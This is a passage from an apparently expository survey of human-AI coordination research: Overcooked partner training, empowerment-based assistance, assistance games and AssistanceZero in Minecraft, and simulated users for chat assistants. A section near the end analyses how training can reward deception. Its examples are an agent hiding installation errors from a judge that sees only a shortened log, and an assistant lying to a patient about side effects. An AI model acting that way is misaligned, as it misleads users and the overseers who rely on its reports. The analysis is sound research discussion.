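Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined artificial partners with human data. Their method, GAMMA, trains an encoder to turn a recorded game into a latent vector $z$, much as VPL does with a user's labels. A decoder then predicts the player's next action from $z$ and what has happened so far. Once trained, the decoder can produce a new partner from any vector, including ones that lie between the players in the data. The assistant's policy $\pi$ trains to maximise

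$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[V(\pi,\mu_z)\big]$$

where $\mu_z$ is the partner generated from $z$, and $V$ is the expected return when the two play together.

The researchers first trained the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents. For the human-adaptive version, they then fine-tuned it on at most a few dozen human games and centred $p(z)$ on the average vector for those games. Most of the variety came from the artificial agents, and the human games shifted the assistant's practice towards partners that resembled people.

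The study tested nine kinds of agent with 80 people in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, and the other was a new version of it where cooks could make onion or tomato soup and one wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. MEP, another method for creating varied partners, rewards a population of agents for behaving less predictably.

| Partners used in training | Average score, Counter Circuit | Average score, onion or tomato kitchen |
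|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA trained on the MEP population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA trained on human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA trained on the MEP population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Here the cloned human was a better training partner than the FCP population in both kitchens, the reverse of Strouse and colleagues' result. Liang and colleagues built the FCP population from 8 agents instead of 32, but this probably isn't the main reason for the reversal. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a clone, using 8 agents instead of 32 only reduced deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1. The learning algorithm and the amount of human data also differed between the two studies, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

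The combined method had the highest average in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but by the scores in the table, it led MEP by only 20% in Counter Circuit and the cloned human by only 9% in the other kitchen, which has more possible strategies. The 9% lead wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.426), so a simple clone was a strong competitor there.

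Human games were particularly useful there because an artificial population can miss a strategy. None of the CoMeDi agents learned to use tomatoes, so GAMMA couldn't generate that strategy from their games, and training on those games raised the score only from 27.1 to 34.7. A few human games show how people play, but they are not enough on their own to build a reliable generator.

A person can make up for a bad partner by doing more of the work, so some differences between agents also don't show up in the scores. Liang and colleagues found that in the onion or tomato kitchen, people rated the version of GAMMA trained only on human games more highly than the clone-trained agent, even though the GAMMA agent scored lower on average. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore counts collisions per delivery as well as the score in its study with 40 people.

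### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA chooses its practice partners at random, so an assistant may spend most of its time with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second agent, an adversary, that searches for difficult partners. An adversary rewarded simply for low scores would choose partners who ruin the game. Their method, GOAT, instead rewards it for *regret*:

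$$\text{regret}=V(\mu_z,\mu_z)-V(\mu_z,\pi)$$

Regret is how much better the partner does with a copy of itself than with the assistant. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the assistant has a regret of 60, so the assistant has something to learn from it. A partner that scores 0 with everyone has a regret of 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The adversary also can't change the generator, which has learned only from cooperative games. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method did better in tests with real people than five earlier methods, including GAMMA, FCP and training with a clone.

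### One kitchen or thousands

Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with the clone helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, not because the clone imitated people. They thought this unlikely, since the jointly trained agents and the planners still had trouble with people or clones. As a test, they suggested training a single agent to play in arbitrary kitchens, where self-play might force it to learn more general habits that also work with people.

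Later work further supports this explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) changed self-play training so that agents also practised from situations they might reach with an unfamiliar partner. They concluded that most failures to coordinate in Overcooked came from agents not having seen enough situations, and that the game was therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Their new version of the game includes tasks where wide experience isn't enough and the two players have to agree on a convention as they play.

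Jha and colleagues ran a test close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed, and found that self-play across many kitchens helped agents work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) then combined many kitchens with many partners. They trained a population of agents separately by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population in those kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later.

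To make that prediction, an agent has to know the rules of the kitchen and anticipate its partner's move. This agent learned with PPO and no human data, but its training gave it a model of its partner. When the researchers removed the prediction task, its scores with unfamiliar agents were clearly lower.

In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other methods in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other methods had trained specifically in each. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with GAMMA or GOAT, so no study yet shows which of the recent methods works best with people.

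These results weaken the case for human data in a small kitchen with a known score, where artificial partners can cover most of what people might do. The case is stronger when people use strategies that self-play doesn't find, or want something the score doesn't measure. A model trained to imitate people can still fail in situations its data doesn't cover, and one way to address this is to combine imitation with planning. Language models that simulate users likewise need to be tested for whether they resemble real people.

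### Helping without working out the goal

All of these agents know that soup earns points. If the assistant doesn't know what the person wants, it could try to infer the goal, or it could try to make the person's actions more effective whatever the goal is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) takes the second approach. Its assistant maximises *effective empowerment*, a measure of how much the person's current action influences what happens later:

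$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action, $s_t$ is the current state and $s^+$ is the state at some random later time. $I$ is mutual information, the same measure used earlier for choosing informative questions. It is high if knowing the person's action makes the later state much easier to predict.

Suppose a person is equally likely to turn left or right, and each turn leads to a different room. We can predict which room they will be in from the way they turned, so the action carries 1 bit of information about the room. If boxes in one doorway force them into the same room whichever way they turn, the action carries 0 bits. An assistant that moves the boxes raises the measure from 0 to 1 bit without knowing which room the person wants.

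To calculate this in larger tasks, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the future twice, once with the person's action as an input and once without it. The assistant earns more reward when including the action raises the predicted probability of what actually happens.

The researchers proved that effective empowerment is connected to what people want, but only under strong assumptions. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, with reliability $\beta$. Their possible goals must be spread evenly over all the states of the world, and every state must be reachable. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

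$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward across all those possible goals and $e$ is about 2.718. For a given $\beta$, making $\mathcal{E}$ four times as large doubles the minimum value that $\mathcal{J}$ can have.

A higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher average, and even a higher average doesn't guarantee that any particular person will do better. The assumption about goals is also unrealistic for the shelf example, because the builder wants a bookcase or a shoe rack, and almost no other arrangement of the parts would be useful to them.

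The first experiments used a grid where the assistant could move blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, an earlier empowerment method learned faster than the new method and did equally well in the end. With five to ten blocks, the new method did much better, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

The researchers then tested the assistant in Overcooked with a cloned human:

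| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Assistant that infers the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but the baselines were weak. In Cramped Room, an assistant that acted at random did far better than one that tried to infer the reward. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the known score, such as Carroll and colleagues' PPO agent, so it doesn't show how much reward the assistant lost by not knowing the goal. It also didn't include real people. The assistant learned by trial and error alongside the clone, so it still needed a human model to train with, even though it didn't try to infer the clone's goal.

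In one game in Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the clone to put an onion in a pot, then added one to the same pot. Filling another pot that was already nearly full might have produced soup sooner, but using the clone's pot gave the clone's choice more influence over what happened next.

People don't always want more influence. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that tried to keep those choices open would work against the family. The shelf robot could make a similar mistake if it maximised the builder's influence. Fastening the back board commits the builder to a bookcase rather than a shoe rack, so the robot might be slow to hand over the screws.

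When several people share a space, designers also have to decide whose influence the assistant should increase, since giving one person more control can leave another with less. According to the paper, reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that reduces someone's influence, and a politician could use such an agent against opponents.

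## A Minecraft building assistant that is not told the goal

Most of the Overcooked agents knew from the start that soup earned points, but a building assistant has to work out what the person is building. Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks, allows far more possibilities than a bookcase and a shoe rack. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the game. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't, and the two can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the person does.

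### One score for two players

The researchers treated this as an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. A person H and an assistant R act in the same world. At the start, chance picks an initial state $s_1$ and a set of reward parameters $\theta$, which describe what the person wants. Both players know how likely each $\theta$ was, but only the person sees which one came up. At every step both see the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. Their joint return is

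$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\big],\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant. The person's policy can depend on $\theta$. The assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far.

An assistant can share a person's reward function without copying the person's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn to get coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself.

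A shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In another of their examples, a person makes two office items and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each 1.00, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behavior and starts with no idea of the values would learn only that a paperclip is worth less than 0.5. Its average estimate of a paperclip's value would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

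The most efficient way to do a job is therefore not always the best way to demonstrate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to realize this and choose demonstrations that teach well, which violates the robot's assumption that people simply choose the actions with the highest reward. They tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than efficient ones did on all three measures.

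Although each player's best choice depends on the other's, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with one hidden state for every combination of world state and $\theta$. In this POMDP, an imaginary coordinator sees what both players can see and gives each a rule to follow. The assistant can therefore play its part in an optimal pair knowing only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But the coordinator has to program both players, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program the person.

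AssistanceZero relies on a different reduction, which Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah, Freire and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). If we model the person with a policy fixed in advance, the person becomes part of the environment. The assistant acts, the human model responds, and the world moves to a new state. The problem is then a POMDP in which the assistant is the only decision-maker and $\theta$ is hidden. Its solution is the best response to that human model. How well it works with a real person depends on how closely the person resembles the model.

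### Acting while still unsure

In the POMDP, the assistant learns the reward while it helps, so it can start on the parts it is sure of and leave the rest until it knows more. An alternative is to learn the reward first, from demonstrations or comparisons, and then build whatever scores highest.

Suppose the walls of a house are equally likely to be 3 or 4 blocks high, and a fourth row would take 20 blocks. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If the assistant builds the fourth row immediately, its expected reward is 0, because it is equally likely to gain or lose 20 points. It could instead dig the foundation, which is the same for both heights, and watch how high the person builds. If that reveals the height, the assistant adds the fourth row only when it belongs there, and its expected reward is 10. The assistant could remove a wrong row, but building and removing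 it would waste 40 actions.

Now suppose the assistant has already built the walls 4 high, and the person removes a block from the top row. The human model gives this action a probability of 0.2 if the person wants 3 rows and 0.01 if they want 4. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(3\mid\text{removal})=\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.95$$

The assistant's expected gain is now 0.90 points for each further block it takes off the top row, so it should probably remove the rest.

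If people often remove blocks by accident, the 0.01 might really be 0.1. The same removal then raises the belief in 3 rows only to 67%, and the expected gain per block falls to 0.33. The assistant may do better to work elsewhere and see what the person does next. A second removal would raise the belief to 80% and a fourth to 94%, if the removals are independent. An assistant that used 0.01 when the true figure was 0.1 would be 95% sure after one removal but wrong a third of the time.

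### Games with a handful of goals

Early work on assistance games studied very small games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person already knows everything the assistant is trying to learn. This exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the joint problem and let them drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. They could then solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person got more reward. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, games in this line of work were small grid worlds with around ten possible reward functions or fewer.

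*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from what they say as well as what they do. In one of the paper's two settings, a person in a maze of locked doors wants one of four gems, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. The person moves for a while and then gives one instruction, which may be ambiguous. For each gem, the assistant works out a joint plan and estimates how likely someone following it would be to move as the person did. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to give the same instruction. The assistant multiplies these probabilities for each gem to form its belief about which one the person wants.

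This belief update can go wrong when the assistant has stood still so far. It could treat its own idleness as part of the joint plan and conclude that the person must want a gem they can reach without help. Tan and colleagues avoid this by counting only the person's actions as evidence.

Over 30 problems, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 74%, compared with 55% when it used only the words and 31% when it used only the movements. Human judges gave it 67%. The assistant could also help while unsure of the goal. When it was asked to open a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to two of the gems. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the person it helped was a program that followed the kind of joint plan the assistant expected.

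The method lists every possible goal and updates the probability of each one, which is easy with four gems or a dozen household chores. Tan and colleagues say that it fails when there are too many possible goals, plans and commands. The method also makes each decision as if the uncertainty would disappear immediately afterwards, so it never acts just to gain information.

### A house with more than $10^{400}$ possibilities

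In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, the building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study, scaled down where necessary. The researchers kept some houses out of training to use in tests.

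The reward for each step is the fall in the distance to the goal:

$$r_t=d(s_t,\theta)-d(s_{t+1},\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the blueprint, and $d$ is the smallest number of blocks left to place or break to finish the house. *AssistanceZero* prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise progress. This must be a slip, because the paper also gives +1 as the reward for a correct action. As with the change in utility that rewarded the playroom agents, an assistant gains nothing overall by placing and breaking the same block.

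The researchers first tried PPO, training the assistant beside a fixed human model that imitated real players, but the resulting assistant hardly helped. An assistant that is right about a block with probability $q$ earns $2q-1$ on average by placing it, which is negative whenever $q$ is below a half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to leave the blocks alone. The shared reward also depends on everything the person does, which makes it harder to tell whether the assistant's own action was good.

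To reduce this noise, they tried rewarding PPO only for the assistant's own blocks. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. They also added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The changes helped a little:

| Assistant, tested with the imitation model | House completed | Human model's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
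|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The actions in the table are blocks that the human model placed or broke.

### How AssistanceZero decides

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It builds on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. The building assistant can't tell what the person will do next, or whether a block will turn out to be correct, so its network has to predict both. The network reads the history $h$ of everything that has happened, and has four outputs, or heads:

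- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head* estimates the reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The *human action head* gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

The goal head makes the huge number of possible houses manageable by predicting each location separately. With 1,100 locations and ten block types, it produces 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of $10^{400}$ houses. Separate predictions can't represent that the top row is either all there or all missing. But the distance to the goal is a sum over locations, so they are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action.

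Before acting, the assistant runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible futures one at a time. At each point in an imagined future, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi^\phi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of trying $a$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\pi^\phi$ is the policy head's probability for $a$, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried each action. Suppose the search has tried digging nine times, with an average result of 0.6, and has never tried a wall block, whose $Q$ is also set to 0.6. The policy probability is 0.5 for digging and 0.3 for the wall block. With $c=1$, digging scores $0.6+0.15$ and the wall block scores $0.6+0.9$, so the search tries the wall block next.

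The search then draws a human action from the human action head, works out the new state, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. When it reaches a state it hasn't explored, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 100 of these runs, or 20 when playing with people, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often.

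Simulated human actions also update the simulated beliefs. If the simulated person removes a top block, that removal becomes part of the goal head's input history and lowers its estimate of the wall's height. The search can therefore assign a higher value to waiting for the person to reveal something than to guessing. It estimates the reward for the person's block using the belief after that action, because people's actions provide information about the blueprint. For the assistant's block, it uses the belief from before the action, because the assistant's choices provide no information about the house. Tan and colleagues' assistant does not treat its own actions as evidence for the same reason.

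After each round of practice, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[&w_1D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}}\,\Vert\,\pi^\phi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)+w_2\big(\hat V^\phi(h_t)-G_t\big)^2-w_3\log\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\\&+w_4D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\,\Vert\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big)-w_5\log\hat p^\phi(a_t^H\mid h_t)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

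The first term trains the policy head to match the search's choices, so that the network gradually learns to act without the search. The second trains the value head to predict $G_t$, the discounted reward that actually followed. The third trains the goal head to give the true blueprint a high probability, which is possible because the researchers know the blueprint in every practice game. The fifth trains the network to give the person's actual next action a high probability.

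The fourth term holds the goal head close to $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction it made when the game was recorded. Without this term, the goal head overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently, and the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25% in a smaller test. Memory mattered more, since a version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful.

The search seems to matter mainly during training. When the researchers switched it off in testing and let the policy head act alone, the assistant still built 27% of the house. Training PPO to predict the blueprint as an extra task didn't produce the best PPO assistant, so a goal prediction seems to need a planner that uses it. But the comparison isn't quite even, because by the listed settings AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps and the PPO assistant for 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero also ran up to 100 simulations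 before each step. PPO might have narrowed the gap with more training, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 variants in their main set of tests and none came close.

### A human model from 18 recordings

Both algorithms trained alongside a human model, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much the model helped. A separate set of experiments compared eight such models. The data came from 18 recorded episodes in which five people built houses, working alone in half the episodes and, in the other half, with an experienced player who, like the assistant, couldn't see the blueprint.

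Two models learned to build quickly by reinforcement learning, without these recordings. One of them used a version of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three models were trained by behaviour cloning on the solo episodes, the assisted episodes, or both. The other three each combined one of these clones with tree search, a method called piKL. It searches for actions that bring the house closer to completion, starting from the clone's prediction of what a person would do.

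A good model should predict people's actions and build at a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues measured prediction by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. A lower cross-entropy means better prediction.

| Model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
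|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, the clone's 1.89 means that it typically gave the person's actual move a 15% probability, compared with 0.1% for AlphaZero's model. The two models trained only on reward built much faster than people but predicted their moves very badly. The clone predicted best but worked slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated and left it in situations that the recordings didn't cover. Adding planning made the predictions slightly less accurate and brought the pace close to that of real people.

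The constant $c$ in the search formula sets the balance. At 10, the model built faster than people. At 50, it predicted them better but built too slowly, so the researchers chose 30. They then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-based models produced the worst.

The piKL model, however, plans as if the other player will do nothing. It can reflect how people respond to help only through the clone it is built on, which learned this from nine assisted episodes. Someone who got used to the assistant might leave it the foundations, or outline a roof and wait for it to fill in the rest. Someone who had learned to teach, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect, might place a block mainly as a hint. The model includes little of this behavior, so an assistant trained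 on it may be slow to respond to such hints.

### What people thought of it

Using the piKL model, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first was similar to autocomplete in a code editor. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 episodes of the clone building houses, with the blueprint removed. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced player in the assisted recordings, similar to the supervised fine-tuning stage for a chat assistant. In the human study, 16 people each built a house that none of the assistants had trained on. After one practice build, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in an order that varied between participants. They weren't told which assistant was which.

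| Help | Human model's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero reduced the human model's work by 27% while completing slightly more of the house. This comparison favours AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same human model. In the human study, which is the better test, people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself.

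With 16 people, the ratings are only approximate. The 90% interval for AssistanceZero runs from 2.7 to 3.5, and for the human expert from 3.5 to 4.5. Still, 18 recordings from five people produced an assistant that other people found useful on houses it had not been trained on. The researchers made up for the shortage of human data with millions of steps of simulated practice, which also required a supply of blueprints and a program to score each block.

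Everyone in the study was copying a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. A person designing a house as they go might remove a block because they changed their mind, and the assistant has no way to represent that. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant might have been less useful to someone who wanted a bridge.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

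Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test an assistant trained by RLHF. They give three reasons. First, RLHF usually involves one agent, and the standard methods are hard to apply when there is a second player. Second, RLHF for chat assistants usually compares two versions of a single reply. The equivalent here would be to compare two single actions, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. Third, supervised fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

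The first two reasons are good ones for not copying the method used to train chat assistants, but other forms of feedback exist. DeepMind's raters marked moments of progress and error in long recordings of an agent working with a person, and a language model compared whole conversations in the teaching experiment from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. A rater could mark a helpful minute of building in the same way, though training the playroom agents took about five million marks. The third reason is weaker. RLHF raised the playroom agents' success rate by nearly 20 percentage points over imitation, so supervised fine-tuning may be a poor substitute for it in a long task with two players.

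The fine-tuned assistant also had little to learn from, because its examples of good help came from nine episodes with one experienced player. InstructGPT's labellers, by comparison, wrote more than 11,000 replies. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of the nine episodes. But the two assistants, rated 3.1 and 1.7, differed in data, practice and access to the true score, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from planning under uncertainty.

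### Guarantees when both sides are learning

A real person adapts to the assistant, so both learn at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well two such learners can do. In each round of their game, the person sees the current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. For example, they might have to work out that one tap on the table means "pass the screws" and two taps mean "hold the board".

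The researchers measure failure by *assistance regret*:

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all $T$ rounds, and the second is what the two learners earned. Their algorithms achieve $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 63%. If the best pair would have averaged 0.8 per round, the learners' average is guaranteed to approach at least 0.51.

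The 63% comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response to each action the person might take. The person picks the entry that suits them best at the time. A new entry adds less value when the menu already has a good one, and efficient algorithms for choosing sets with such diminishing returns can guarantee 63% of the best possible value. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share while its regret grows acceptably slowly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Particular games may be much easier than this worst case.

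To achieve this, the person keeps to one policy for long stretches and the assistant adapts quickly after each change. The total regret then grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, the total regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

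The assumptions behind these bounds don't match Minecraft well. Every round lasts a single step, the assistant sees the reward each time, the preferences can't depend on earlier rounds, and the person has to follow a particular algorithm. In the building game, one goal lasts for up to 1,500 steps, and a real user doesn't send the assistant a score after each block. The bounds also grow quickly with the number of actions. With ten actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound gives no guarantee until about 100 million rounds, and the version with a shared code gives none until about 10,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bounds may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary, and they list long interactions with one fixed preference as an open problem.

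### Does the motive to deceive disappear?

RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling the person who rates it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the assistant's reward depends on the person's true goal rather than their opinion of the result. This is correct in the Minecraft game, where a program checks every block against the blueprint, so a wall that only looks finished to the person earns no extra reward.

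But the protection comes from the blueprint and the program that computes the score. Any method that trained on the same score would have it, including the unhelpful PPO assistants that shared the full reward. The assistance game adds a reason for the assistant to find out what the person wants. Someone still has to supply realistic goals for training and score success on each, and no scoring program exists for most of what people ask of a chat assistant.

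For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting many written task descriptions, then having one model play the person and another use the description to judge whether the task was done. They claim only that this would reduce the incentive for deception. Because the judge has the task description, an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still have to convince the judge. But if the judge can also be fooled, training will reward the assistant for fooling it.

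The software example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that what an agent learns can depend on what its judge sees. The agent can stop after installing a driver, or go on to install a second program and hide any errors. A judge that inspected the computer would give each choice its true average score, 0 for stopping and −0.5 for continuing, so the agent would learn to stop. A judge that read the same shortened log as the user, and drew the same conclusions from it, would give stopping −0.2 and continuing 0.4. The agent would then learn to hide the errors, even though the judge knew exactly what the user wanted.

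Scoring an assistant accurately on the outcome can also reward lying. Suppose a patient needs a medicine but would refuse it if they heard about a very rare side effect. An assistant scored only on whether the patient recovers would score higher by saying that there are no side effects. To prevent this, the developers would have to anticipate the problem before training and include the patient's interest in being told the truth in the reward.

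Code is more promising, because a goal can be a set of tests. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice. But it has no such reason to look for bugs that the tests don't cover.

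## Simulated users for training chat assistants

Researchers have already trained chat assistants in much the way Laidlaw and colleagues suggest. A language model plays the user, with instructions such as "you want a cover letter for a nursing job", but its opening message might ask only for a cover letter. The assistant sees only the messages, so it has to guess the job or ask. After several turns, a judge that has read both the instructions and the conversation gives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

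The model that plays the user is called a *user simulator*, and it serves as the human model in this set-up. The judge stands in for the person's reward function. Training can go wrong if simulated users don't behave like real ones, or if the judge rewards things that real users don't want.

The earlier cover-letter example shows why the simulator's behaviour matters. Guessing between two jobs averaged 0.5, and asking first averaged 0.85, but that calculation assumed that the user always answers. If the user answers with probability $p$ and otherwise tells the assistant to get on with it, asking averages

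$$0.95p+0.5(1-p)-0.1=0.4+0.45p$$

Asking beats guessing only if the probability $p$ that the user answers is above 0.22. An assistant trained with a simulated user who answers every question will learn to ask every time. If real users answer one question in five, asking averages 0.49, and they would be slightly better off with a guess.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulated users to estimate how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. For a reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, they define the *multiturn-aware reward* as

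$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's hidden goal, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, and $f$ is a possible continuation. The researchers estimated this average by having the assistant and the simulator continue the conversation three separate times, for up to two more turns each, and scoring each result. The simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

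The score for a conversation has three parts:

$$R^*(t\mid g)\approx S(t,y_g)-\min\big[k\,n(t),\,1\big]+R_{\text{judge}}(t)$$

$S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running code or measuring how closely a document matches the one the simulated user had in mind. The middle term penalizes length, where $n(t)$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). With the setting for documents, the penalty for a 2,000-token conversation is 0.2. The last term is a language model's score of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

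In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a program immediately, assuming that the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. The trained model asked which options the user wanted. A helpfulness judge that saw only these replies preferred the program. A check of the final answer gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. Once the simulation ran for two more turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a working program.

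Lang and colleagues got no benefit from labels based on simulated outcomes, perhaps because the labels reflected how the assistant behaved before training. In two versions of CollabLLM, the simulations use the model being trained, so the scores reflect its current behaviour.

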